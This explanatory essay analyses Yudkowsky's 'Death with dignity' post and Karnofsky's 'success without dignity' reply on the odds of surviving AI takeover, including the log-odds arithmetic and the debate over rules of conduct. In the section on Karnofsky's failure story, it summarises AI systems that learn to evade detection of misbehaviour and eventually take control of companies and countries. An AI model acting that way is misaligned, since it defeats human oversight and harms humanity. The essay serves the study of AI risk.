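# "Death with dignity" and "success without dignity": an exchange over whether humanity can survive advanced AI

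## The two posts and their background

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on artificial intelligence (AI), wrote on the web forum LessWrong that advanced AI was all but certain to kill everyone. He said humanity would not solve the technical problem in time, or even try very hard. He proposed that people who cared aim only to help the species die with slightly more dignity. In March 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a reply. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the field working on the danger would barely grow in size or influence and would make no very surprising discovery. Luck and imperfect precautions might still be enough, an outcome he called "success without dignity".

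Both men believed the danger was real and possibly close. Karnofsky wrote that his post should not make anyone relax, and he granted that humanity could be doomed even if its efforts went as well as anyone could reasonably expect. They disagreed about how bad the odds were and about what a person who accepts either estimate should do.

Their shared worry begins with how developers make modern AI systems. Developers don't write out what a system should want, but train it over a very large number of trials towards behaviour that scores well. In 2022, researchers could say little about what went on inside the resulting systems. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even where they cannot check whether it does. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared this task to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar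 company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child and some want the money, and the child has no easy way to tell them apart. If alignment fails in powerful enough systems, the result could be an AI takeover, in which systems with their own goals gain control over the future at humanity's expense.

### From a chat in 2021 to the post of April 2022

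Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on alignment well before the large AI companies did. By his own account, he had fought hardest when he put humanity's chances of survival near 50%. He had burned himself out to some degree, and by 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

Yudkowsky had spoken of dying with dignity before he wrote the post. In early September 2021 he held an online chat with anonymous guests, and MIRI published an edited transcript that November. One guest asked how he would reassign the researchers present if he were dictator. Yudkowsky replied that his first answer was "I don't know". He saw no way out through hard work alone. One could hope for a miracle, he said, and preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". By the mainline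 he meant the course of events he thought most likely, and by a miracle, a surprise that breaks his model of the world in a helpful direction, though not necessarily one of negligible probability. The later post develops the same argument, that whatever improves humanity's position on the expected, losing course also leaves it better placed to use a lucky break.

Another guest asked whether the problem was mainly technical or mainly social, and Yudkowsky said it was technical. Even if a few well-meaning projects coordinated and one of them reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the general range of human intellectual abilities) first, he said, it would still not know how to align a system strong enough to stop everyone else, and the next builder would arrive three months to two years later. He expected DeepMind to get there first and thought Anthropic might also hold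 back if it came second. Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies with stolen code would follow. The guest objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity as a whole could decline to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was technical relative to any level of coordination he found remotely plausible.

If that answer was right, secrecy, diplomacy and delay provide more time, but that time saves nobody without progress on alignment. He said as much when a guest asked what dying with more dignity would involve in practice. He suggested that officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code is as bad as a full nuclear launch, and that AI companies might publish less or agree not to race. He was not sure that any of this could happen in real life. He himself wanted to be able to run large machine-learning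 projects privately with people he trusted, because he thought any miracle would probably need them. He had no direction to give on alignment research. In a preface to the transcript, he passed on a warning from Andrew Critch, another researcher in the field, that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling. He added that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort of people who would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

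More transcripts followed over the winter, as part of an effort to make MIRI's reasoning clearer to people who did not share it. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) closed the series on 2 March 2022. Yudkowsky opened the April post, a month later, by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment. He wrote that the schemes of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, were too complicated to work in real life, and that Chris Olah's attempts to read neural networks from the inside would at best produce a speculative warning that nobody knew how to act on. He then defined dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival and worked out the implications through questions and answers.

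### Karnofsky's nearcasts

Karnofsky came to the subject as a funder. He found it hard to say what was worth paying for, because many actions that would help under one theory of how advanced AI arrives would do harm under another. To make this easier, he proposed "nearcasting" in 2022, which means answering the strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI (his term for AI with world-changing consequences) arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name plays on "nowcasting", as when a polling site estimates who would win an election if it took place today.

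Karnofsky's nearcast involves two imaginary organizations. Magma, a company, has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year by training a system on human approval across many kinds of task. It can delay deploying a system for six to twenty-four months for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying something similar in that time. IAIA, an international agency, tracks such projects and acts against the dangerous ones. Karnofsky assumed that both would behave well and trust each other, and he admitted that this setup was optimistic.

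Karnofsky gave several reasons for nearcasting. A concrete near-term picture gives people a starting point for asking how a later world would differ. Thinking ahead is also most useful for worlds in which AI comes soon, because they leave the least time to react. And if people repeat the exercise every few years, they can see how their conclusions change, which provides some feedback in a subject that offers very little. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight, and he considered the method far less trustworthy than good natural science. One commenter called the name "pretty fake" because nowcasters have a record of successful forecasts to extrapolate from and nearcasters have none. That is a fair criticism of the name, but it applies less to the method, which Karnofsky offered as a way to compare actions. A more serious limit is that a nearcast goes out of date,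 because it is based on the training methods and companies of the year in which it is written.

Karnofsky (2023) then published the failure story, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog, Cold Takes, on 13 January. In the story, companies train away each misbehaviour they notice, and the systems learn to avoid getting caught. People who ask for a delay lose the argument to people who point to competitors. In the end, AI systems run companies and whole countries, and humans either die out or live on under AI control with no way back. Takeover in Karnofsky's sense therefore includes futures in which people survive, whereas Yudkowsky wrote of death throughout, so a probability of takeover is not the same as a probability of death.

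Karnofsky also wrote two success stories, one with a fairly gradual "takeoff" (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger) and one with a more abrupt takeoff. Both depend on a leading AI company and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making a great many good choices. A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky could accept both stories and remain just as pessimistic, because they doubted that anyone would choose so well. In his March 2023 reply, Karnofsky addressed that doubt by dropping the requirement of good choices by key actors and asking whether humanity might survive anyway. He conceded that many people would find his picture vague, wishful and wildly unrealistic, and that they might be right.

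### How much of the April post was a joke

Yudkowsky's post was dated April Fool's Day, and its title announced "death with dignity" as a new strategy for MIRI. Readers could not tell how much of it he meant, even from the ending. In the last group of questions (Q6), an imagined reader asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. When the imagined reader expresses relief, Yudkowsky tells him that only he can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to work out what is true.

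Just before Q6, Yudkowsky discusses people who might panic if others talked plainly about the end of the world, and he remarks that one should leave them an easy line of retreat. Q6 provides one by giving anyone who prefers not to believe the rest permission to stop there.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered the question in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the institute, both read beforehand and endorsed. As far as Bensinger knew, only the title and the answer to Q6 were jokes. The title was a joke because neither believing that the odds are terrible nor adopting a frame of mind is a strategy. Bensinger said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion, with no more hyperbole than his posts usually contain, and rejected the idea that it was a preview for some worse day. He did say that phrases like "0% probability" were colloquial, which matters because a probability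 of exactly zero has no finite log odds and no project could improve on it.

Two of the people who would know best endorsed this account, so there is little reason to doubt it. The confusion was still foreseeable. The reader Bensinger was answering pointed out that a post that jokes about which of its parts are jokes will mislead people, and in a later thread a commenter defending MIRI agreed that the April Fool's framing had been a mistake. The same commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had not expected such a large reaction, since he had published much the same thought in the same words the previous November.

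### What MIRI's staff believed

The title could be read as a joke, so Bensinger clarified MIRI's actual position by marking five possible readings of it true or false. The one he accepted was that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low and would run the organisation accordingly. He added that this was not a big change. In 2014, a newspaper had paraphrased Soares as giving a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose to double figures for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation impressed him, but later came back down.

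The other four readings were false. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk or committed itself to pessimism regardless of the evidence. It would not require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity, and they chose their own directions without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. Not everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. (MIRI did shift its strategy towards policy and public communication in 2024.) Bensinger could only guess why Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually grown gloomier and less sure which actions would help, and had come to see candid conversation across the wider community as one of the better remaining hopes.

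He had some numbers for the claim about the research team from a survey he had run a year earlier. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reported answers from 44 of roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He had sent the questions to 17 people at MIRI, and five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation. Those five answered the second of his two questions with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

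These figures are the respondents' estimates of how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. This includes futures in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had, and excludes catastrophes that somebody causes on purpose with an obedient AI. One respondent from the wider sample, who answered 20%, said that the figure would have been lower if the question had covered only destroying the world or a future with very negative value. So one cannot subtract these numbers from 100 to get a chance of survival. They still serve Bensinger's purpose, since three of the five respondents left about a 30% chance or more that misaligned AI would not ruin the future. Five replies out of 17 are too few to show what MIRI as a whole believed, and Bensinger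 warned that the sample might be biased in either direction. He doubted that the range of views had changed much by April 2022.

Across all respondents, the median answer to the same question was 30% and the mean was about 40%. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question, which concerned too little technical safety research, but only 58% of the comparable group did so in the survey. Yudkowsky's near-certainty was far from the middle of his own field, at least among those who replied. Karnofsky's "more than 10%" looks modest by comparison, although he was assuming that the field stops growing, a condition that Bensinger's survey did not impose.

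## What "dignity" measures in each post

Karnofsky took the word "dignity" from Yudkowsky's title but gave it a different meaning. Yudkowsky defines dignity as what a person or project adds to humanity's chance of survival, and he counts it in units. Karnofsky uses the word to mean roughly the amount of competent effort people put into preventing an AI takeover. The two titles therefore contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

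### From probability to bits

Yudkowsky wrote that "the measuring units of dignity are over humanity's log odds of survival". Let p be the probability that humanity survives. The odds of survival are p/(1 − p), the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit:

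bits = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance of survival sits at zero bits, because the odds are 1 to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Lower probabilities have negative values. One more bit always doubles the odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

| Starting probability | Odds | Bits | Probability after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
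| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

For small changes, the gain in probability per bit is p(1 − p) ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. This is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Over a whole bit the formula is only approximate. At 10% it gives 6.2 percentage points, but the true gain is 8.2, because the gain per bit increases as the probability rises towards 50%. A graph of probability against bits is the S-shaped "logistic success curve", which is steep in the middle and nearly flat near 0% and 100%.

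Yudkowsky's example of one bit was a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". The zeros are rounded, as they would be if the chance rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. Doubling the probability p roughly doubles the odds only when p is small, because then 1 − p hardly changes. Going from 10% to 20% takes about 1.17 bits. Going from 25% to 50% triples the odds, which takes 1.58 bits, and no finite number of bits will turn 50% into 100%.

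Yudkowsky did not say how small a probability he meant by "0%". One reader wondered whether he meant something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion, and that one in 100,000 was a lot lower than his own. These figures all look close to zero as percentages but are far apart in bits, the unit Yudkowsky uses to measure dignity. Going from one in a billion to 0.1% is a gain of about 20 bits, the same as going from 0.1% to 99.9%. "0%" therefore leaves his position very vague by his own measure.

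### Where the curve comes from

Yudkowsky had used the curve more than four years earlier in a dialogue about computer security, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, which he wrote in November 2017. According to LessWrong's topic page *security mindset*, a security mindset involves building a positive argument that a system is secure, with as few assumptions as possible and each of them very certain. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that plans to send drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give tips to the company's head, Mr. Topaz, who sees no need to worry about people tricking the drones into handing over money.

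Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that distances on the curve are in "multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". If the odds against Topaz start at 1,000,000 to 1, a tactful conversation might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She says it would make sense to look for improvements in a project whose fundamentals implied a 15% chance. The arithmetic supports her, since the same fivefold improvement, about 2.3 bits, would raise that project's chance to 47%.

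Coral's practical conclusion is the opposite of Yudkowsky's in 2022. She tells Amber that people have to triage their efforts and give up on what they can't salvage. Amber can at least try to get a different drone company started, though Coral doubts she would pick a better leader. Nobody can move their effort to a different Earth, so the flatness of the curve is no longer a reason to work on something else. The remaining problem is motivation, which Yudkowsky addresses by counting progress in bits, since a bit gained at the bottom looks as large as a bit gained anywhere else.

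Yudkowsky valued some bits more than others, though. He said he worked hardest when the curve was steeper because those times are more important. Each bit adds more to the probability of survival where the curve is steeper, so he was judging bits by their effect on that probability. Someone who cared about bits for their own sake would have no reason to work harder at 50% than at 0.1%.

### Whether effort adds bits at a steady rate

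Any probability plotted against its own log odds lies on this S-shaped curve, so the shape proves nothing about AI. The April post's substantive claim, which it assumes without argument, is that a given piece of work moves humanity about the same distance along the horizontal axis wherever humanity starts.

A commenter gave a simple model in which it would be true. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold T, which nobody knows. Quality is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal one) with mean m and spread s. The probability of success is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)), and its natural log odds are (m − T)/s. Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds whatever T is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree about T will still agree on how much the work contributed.

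This depends on the choice of distribution. If quality were normally distributed instead, raising the mean by one standard deviation would add about 2.4 bits when the mean started one standard deviation below the threshold and about 4.1 bits when it started three below. Nobody knows the real distribution, so the steady rate is a convenient assumption.

Log odds are convenient partly because they let people with very different outlooks compare projects. Christiano, whose schemes the post had dismissed, disagreed with most of its empirical claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked valuing actions by log odds. He imagined a great success on a problem that both men consider important, which might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The success would halve the risk by Christiano's estimate and reduce it by about 1% by Yudkowsky's, so the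 two would seem to disagree greatly about the value of the work. Measured in log odds, though, the gain is about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Finding the first digit is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether the lock has three dials or ten. The comparison relies on everyone being able to tell when a digit is right, but in alignment people also dispute which steps are right. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about how doomed humanity is anyway, not about how much a given advance helps. But Yudkowsky dismissed Christiano's own schemes, so the two also disagreed about how many bits those schemes are worth.

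### Averaging bits across possible worlds

Bensinger described maximising dignity as another way of saying maximising the probability that humanity survives and flourishes. This is correct for a single overall probability. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so ranking projects by the survival probability they lead to gives the same order as ranking them by log odds. Using log odds changes how progress feels, but not which project to choose.

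Averaging bits over the possibilities can mislead people who are unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose someone thinks two worlds are equally likely, a grim one where the chance of survival is 0.1% and a hopeful one where it is 50%. Their overall probability of survival is 25.05%. One project would add two bits in the grim world only, and a second would add one bit in the hopeful world only. The average gain is 1 bit for the first project and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks twice as good. But the first raises the overall chance of survival only to 25.2%, while the second raises it to 33.4%.

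Calculating the overall probability of survival before converting it to bits ranks the projects correctly, with a gain of about 0.01 bits for the first and 0.58 for the second. If the two projects require the same resources, the second does more for survival as long as the hopeful world has a credence above about 1.8%. So even people who are nearly sure that Yudkowsky is right may do best to work on things that help if he is wrong. This would not break his rule against pretending that the hopeful world is the real one, because they would still give each world the credence they think it deserves.

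A commenter raised a related objection soon after the post appeared. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival is better than a flat 0.5% chance, since it comes to 0.55% overall. But averaging the log odds of its two outcomes makes it look worse, equivalent to about 0.32%. The commenter pointed out that someone who scored outcomes this way might avoid learning facts relevant to survival. In this example, finding out which of the two chances is the real one would lower the score by about 0.8 bits on average, although it would not make anyone less safe.

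Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to gambling. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling all your money and a 49% chance of ruin has a positive expected return, but someone who expects many more chances to bet should refuse it. Taking ten such bets in a row would leave about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. Sensible gamblers stake a fraction of their money and aim for proportional growth, and he thought people should pursue log odds for a similar reason while the odds of survival are low. His account makes dignity a short-term proxy for survival, since over the long term, he said, "you play for absolute probabilities".

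Among the conditions he listed for the comparison, the gambler must expect further chances of the same kind, and the horizon must be long enough for extra money to stop mattering much. The last condition is important because a gambler with no such limit who cared only about average winnings should take the 51% bet every time. For survival, the equivalent of having enough money is being on the upper part of the curve. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about ten bits to reach even odds. The April post predicts that a handful of projects will contribute a few bits, that further bad news will offset them, and that everyone will then die. The argument for trying to raise the log odds is therefore stronger for someone who thinks humanity could climb out of the bottom of the curve than for someone who shares the post's forecast.

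One reply objected that if people expected a run of future gains, they should already count those gains in today's probability, which would then be higher.

### The everyday sense of the word

Yudkowsky defines dignity in bits fairly late in his post. Before that, he uses the word for something closer to how humanity's end would look to an observer, and his examples describe how seriously and competently people tried. He writes that it is more dignified if the managers of the fatal project received a warning and found reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead anyway, or if somebody at least tried to build the tools for such a warning and ran out of time. A more dignified planet would have identified the hard problems correctly and put thousands of its brightest young people to work on them.

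Yudkowsky connects effort to survival through the lucky break, which is a plausible but loose link. A warning that managers are certain to ignore makes for a better tombstone, but it adds no bits because it doesn't improve the odds of survival. It adds some only if there was a chance that the managers would listen or that someone else would learn from it.

The ordinary meaning of "death with dignity" is even further from Yudkowsky's definition. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of improving the log odds of survival but objects to the name, because most people associate dying with dignity with terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. Another commenter gave the example of a patient who refuses resuscitation in order to die on their own terms. Refusing is dignified in the usual sense but lowers the log odds of survival. By Yudkowsky's definition,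 a dignified patient would arrange to be frozen in the hope of later revival.

### Karnofsky's minimal dignity

Karnofsky kept the part of the idea about effort but dropped the unit of measurement. He didn't define dignity in general, only a "minimal-dignity" future, which meets two pessimistic conditions: the field working on the danger barely grows in size or influence, and it makes no very surprising discovery.

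Karnofsky said in a footnote that these conditions didn't seem to constrain the future very much. An AI company might still invest heavily in checking its systems because it fears lawsuits, for example. But the conditions do rule out some routes to safety. Karnofsky noted that research into the inner workings of AI systems could demonstrate the danger and so lead to a system of standards and monitoring, but he set this use aside because such a system would be far more dignified than the worlds he had in mind. Later in the post he allowed AI systems to help win policymakers over to standards and monitoring. That fits the conditions only if influence gained with AI's help at that later stage doesn't count as growth in the field's influence.

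He expected society's handling of the problem to look like a "dumpster fire" even if it worked. He compared it to a bednet with gaping holes. The net may still help, and even if it doesn't, the person under it may not get malaria. In the same way, people can handle the risk badly and still avoid a takeover.

In this usage, "success without dignity" is the empirical claim that, under the two conditions, the chance of avoiding a takeover is greater than 10%. Evidence about how hard alignment is would help show whether the claim is true.

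Under Yudkowsky's definition, "success without dignity" is close to a contradiction. If dignity is the level of humanity's log odds of survival, a world with a good chance of survival has plenty of dignity, however lazy or foolish its people are. Success without dignity could then only mean surviving against very long odds, such as a 0.1% chance. The phrase makes better sense if dignity means the bits that people add by their efforts. It then describes a world that survives with few added bits because its starting position was never very bad, which is roughly what Karnofsky believed might be true of our world.

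### Two positions on one curve

Karnofsky used Yudkowsky's curve to state his disagreement. "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", he wrote, adding that every improvement helps. Both men thought that marginal effort counts without guaranteeing anything. They disagreed about where humanity is on the curve, and therefore about how much a given improvement raises the chances of survival.

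In the table, a project worth one bit adds 8.2 percentage points to a 10% chance of survival but only 0.1 to a 0.1% chance, a difference of about 80 times. The 0.1% is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky gave no number, and the 10% is Karnofsky's lower bound for avoiding takeover, which is not quite the same as survival. Karnofsky also said that humanity was in the zone where marginal effort is most valuable. That fits the middle of the curve better than 10%, where a bit adds about half as much as it does at 50%. The two statements are compatible because the 10% is a minimum for a future in which the field hardly grows, and he hoped people would do better.

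If a project adds the same number of bits in every world they consider possible, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky should rank it the same, though they may still disagree about how much money, time or reputation to spend on it. Their rankings differ for projects that help only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, such as getting companies to apply existing safety checks. Karnofsky thinks these projects could decide the outcome, while Yudkowsky thinks they improve humanity's chances mainly in worlds he considers unlikely.

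## Yudkowsky's rules of conduct and the objections to them

Much of the April post consists of questions from an imagined reader who wants to know how to behave if humanity is probably going to lose. Yudkowsky answers with rules and usually gives two reasons for each. The short reason is that the alternative would be undignified. The longer one is that it would lower humanity's odds of survival, and he defines dignity in terms of those odds. He says both reasons lead to the same answers, but the short one is quicker to apply.

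### Why he rejects resignation

The imagined reader first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky calls this ridiculous, because giving up would not improve humanity's odds of survival. He also doesn't ask anyone to stop minding the planet's death. He regrets it himself and thinks it beneath him to pretend otherwise. He says people may rest, as he was partly doing himself. But he thinks someone who fights slightly longer dies with slightly more dignity, as long as they don't fool themselves about the likely outcome.

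Some commenters doubted that there was reason to keep working if failure was nearly certain. One wrote that if the effort is futile, it would be more dignified to spend the remaining years on something else of value. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who put the chance of success at about 30%, said that she might have given up the work at the odds Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. Another commenter compared the rule to "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff justifies almost any sacrifice.

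Bensinger replied that the long-term future is worth so much more than a few pleasant years that even poor odds justify the work. He agreed that people should give up if the chance became small enough, but he thought it was nowhere near that small. He said a one in 100 chance would be dire but still far too high to give up on. This answers the objection for anyone who puts the chance at around 1%, but it is less help to someone who puts it at one in a billion.

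### How preparing to lose could help humanity win

Yudkowsky makes the same case for continued effort as he did in the 2021 chat. He expects humanity to lose, but thinks work done in the meantime leaves it better placed to use a miracle, which the post also calls a positive model violation. For example, he thinks Olah's attempts to read neural networks would, on their own, lead only to a warning that nobody could act on. But if someone unexpectedly found out how to build a system that would not plan against its makers, people could check whether the method worked using tools they already had for reading a network's intentions, rather than starting from nothing.

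A commenter offered a political version, arguing that electing a president who understood the problem would not solve it but would make a letter like Einstein's to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb more likely to work.

The argument is most convincing for things useful in many situations, such as trained researchers, money, working tools and a reputation for honesty. It is weaker for work designed around one expected failure, since a surprise big enough to save the world might also make that work irrelevant. Yudkowsky gives no method for telling these two kinds of preparation apart.

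He also warns people not to count on a helpful surprise. When someone is fundamentally wrong about rocketry, their rocket usually explodes even earlier than expected, rather than landing on target with half the fuel. He thinks AI will bring more bad surprises than good ones, and he doesn't expect fear to make anyone more careful. He therefore advises people to set their hearts on dignity, which they can obtain, rather than on survival.

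### Convenient assumptions

The imagined reader then proposes acting as if a clever scheme for saving the world will work, despite strong arguments that it can't, because if those arguments are right everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who reasons like this has stopped living in the real world and is planning for one that is easier to save. In practice, he says, people don't stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false.

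Suppose a plan relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.032%, or about one in 3,000. If the plan would raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points in that case and do nothing otherwise, it raises the overall chance by about 0.01 percentage points. A dull project that adds 0.1 points in the world as it probably is would do about ten times as much good.

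The result depends on the assumptions being independent. If all five would follow from a single fact, such as alignment being fairly easy, their joint probability could be as high as 20%. Betting on one hopeful hypothesis is therefore much less reckless than making five separate assumptions. Yudkowsky nearly grants this when he says that, if expected utility justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make exactly one such assumption, ever. He complains that people who think this way don't keep track of how many they have made.

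People seem to make this mistake even when little is at stake. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning and cope* describes early tests of a planning workshop in which participants played the puzzle game Baba Is You. The organiser saw people "mentally slipping sideways into a more convenient world" more clearly than expected. The original group had only three people, so this evidence is anecdotal. A commenter pointed out that the players were right to assume a solution existed and wrong only about what it was. Alignment researchers have no guarantee that their problem has a solution.

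Yudkowsky also thinks people overrate their schemes. Nobody has built AGI before or can fully test a safety method before depending on it. In such a field, he says, a scheme that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed 40% likely to work would have no chance. He gives no data for these figures. Taken literally, they would also rule out most of the schemes people might use to exploit a lucky break.

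### Weighing several possible worlds

Planning for an unlikely world is reasonable if the planner takes its low probability into account. The earlier comparison of a grim world with a hopeful one did so by weighting each project's effect in a world by the probability of that world. A planner who uses this method is not relying on a convenient assumption, because any harm the project does in other worlds still counts against the project.

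The imagined reader describes the hard case, in which the other worlds look hopeless and so there seems to be nothing in them to harm. Yudkowsky answers that those worlds do contain some hope, in the form of surprises nobody has thought of yet. Suppose such surprises give humanity a 1% chance of survival and a desperate scheme would add 0.1 percentage points. If the scheme used up enough goodwill and talent to reduce the chance of exploiting a surprise by a fifth, it would subtract 0.2 points and do more harm than good. But if the surprises gave only a 0.1% chance in total, the same damage would subtract 0.02 points and the scheme would be worth trying.

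The rule against desperate schemes therefore makes sense only if the unforeseen miracles, taken together, are much more likely than the particular miracle someone has in mind. This is plausible, because a model can be wrong in many ways. But Yudkowsky's own rocket comparison implies that most such errors make things worse, so he can't be very confident about how much hope they offer.

Pessimistic assumptions are safer than optimistic ones. Cryptographers assume that someone is intercepting every message, because a system that stays private under that assumption will also stay private when nobody is listening. Some alignment researchers assume the worst about AI for the same reason. The drawback is that if researchers assume a bad enough worst case, they may make the problem impossible to solve, even if the real problem is solvable.

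### Panic and lying

Yudkowsky tells people not to run through the streets wailing about doom. If they must have a breakdown, they should have it in private or with a trusted friend. He argues that public panic leads onlookers to associate belief in doom with people who can't control their emotions, which would leave believers in a weaker position if a real chance of survival appeared.

The rule still allows people to talk about the danger. Yudkowsky says he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, without much success, and that no plans remained for a panic to disrupt. He now thought humanity would come closer to surviving if people could discuss the danger plainly, even if some who overheard reacted badly.

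The imagined reader also suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep the public calm and raise money from supporters. Yudkowsky objects that if good people lie, nobody can treat their words as evidence, and they can no longer coordinate even with each other. When a real opportunity came, they would first have to persuade everyone they had deceived to believe them.

One commenter thought this exaggerated, since a person who mostly tells the truth still conveys information and people often fail to notice lies. Few would refuse to do business with a man because he lied to his child about the death of the family dog. Another commenter replied by asking what a death row prisoner's claim of innocence is worth. Once people know that someone will lie when the stakes are high enough, they can't rely on that person's word in those situations. Someone who thinks the world is about to end always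 believes the stakes are that high, so the small lies that people forgive are a poor guide to this case.

A different commenter applied the rule to the post itself, arguing that if Yudkowsky believed things were this desperate, then telling readers at the end that it was an April Fool's joke was a lie of the kind he had just forbidden. Yudkowsky replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that calling yourself a teapot isn't a lie when everyone knows you aren't one. The commenter asked what exactly everyone was meant to know in this case, which was a fair question given the confusion the joke had caused.

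### Whether ethics should yield to a small chance

Yudkowsky's last rule is not to break ethical rules for a plan that will fail anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", he writes. He compares people who make such plans to film villains whose grand schemes the audience can see will go wrong.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a proposal to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some people immediately count the chance of getting caught, the loss of trust and the effect of others doing the same as consequences of the robbery. Others count only the help to the poor, and treat everything else as an objection to thinking about consequences at all. He advises the second group to stop calculating expected utilities and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

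Yudkowsky calls himself only "relatively" safe to be around. He would do something extreme and unethical if it would save the world, but he doesn't believe any such option exists. His rule against such acts rests partly on this pessimism and partly on the view that people misjudge the side effects of breaking rules. A reader who prefers Karnofsky's odds can't rely on the first reason, since the world might actually be saved, but the second applies whatever the odds are.

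One commenter rejected the rule, arguing that only results count, however hard people try, so they should break ethical rules if doing so adds even one in 100,000 to the odds of success. The commenter's ideas included mass propaganda, an indefinite halt to the supply of computer chips, and pairing researchers so that one controls an electrode in the pleasure centres of the other's brain. Yudkowsky asked how likely the coordination plans were to work, and how likely the world was to survive if they gained another three or six years. The commenter admitted to being poorly calibrated about chances below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that, in that case, the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway, while damaging the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity.

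Someone else added that people who try to judge such tiny gains often get even the direction wrong. For example, if humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival without the plan, side effects that reduce that chance by a hundredth of its value would cancel a gain of one in 100,000. Nobody can predict the effects of a propaganda campaign that precisely. The commenter may be right that a guaranteed gain of that size would justify a great deal, but nobody can know that they have found one.

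Another participant suspected that people can also be biased in favor of rules, sometimes talking about "unintended consequences" because breaking rules makes them uncomfortable, and that it is easy to stop looking for further effects once you have the answer you wanted.

### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish was willing to assume that humanity is very likely doomed, and objected only to Yudkowsky's name for the goal and the frame of mind it encourages. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. When a player is losing badly, trying to limit the damage almost always fails. A good player works out which draws could still win the game, known as "outs", and plays to be ready if one comes. Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a less depressing name.

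It can sound like the habit of assuming convenient facts, and Ladish acknowledged the risk. He distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. Suppose survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 20% chance. Someone who assumes all five is planning for the 0.032% world described earlier. But a person can work on one of them without believing that the other four will happen. Raising its chance from 20% to 30% would raise humanity's overall chance from 0.032% to 0.048%, an increase of half, or about 0.6 bits.

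Ladish wrote that a player with no outs should look for some rather than take the closest available thing and try to make it work. This might mean looking for alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between AI developers.

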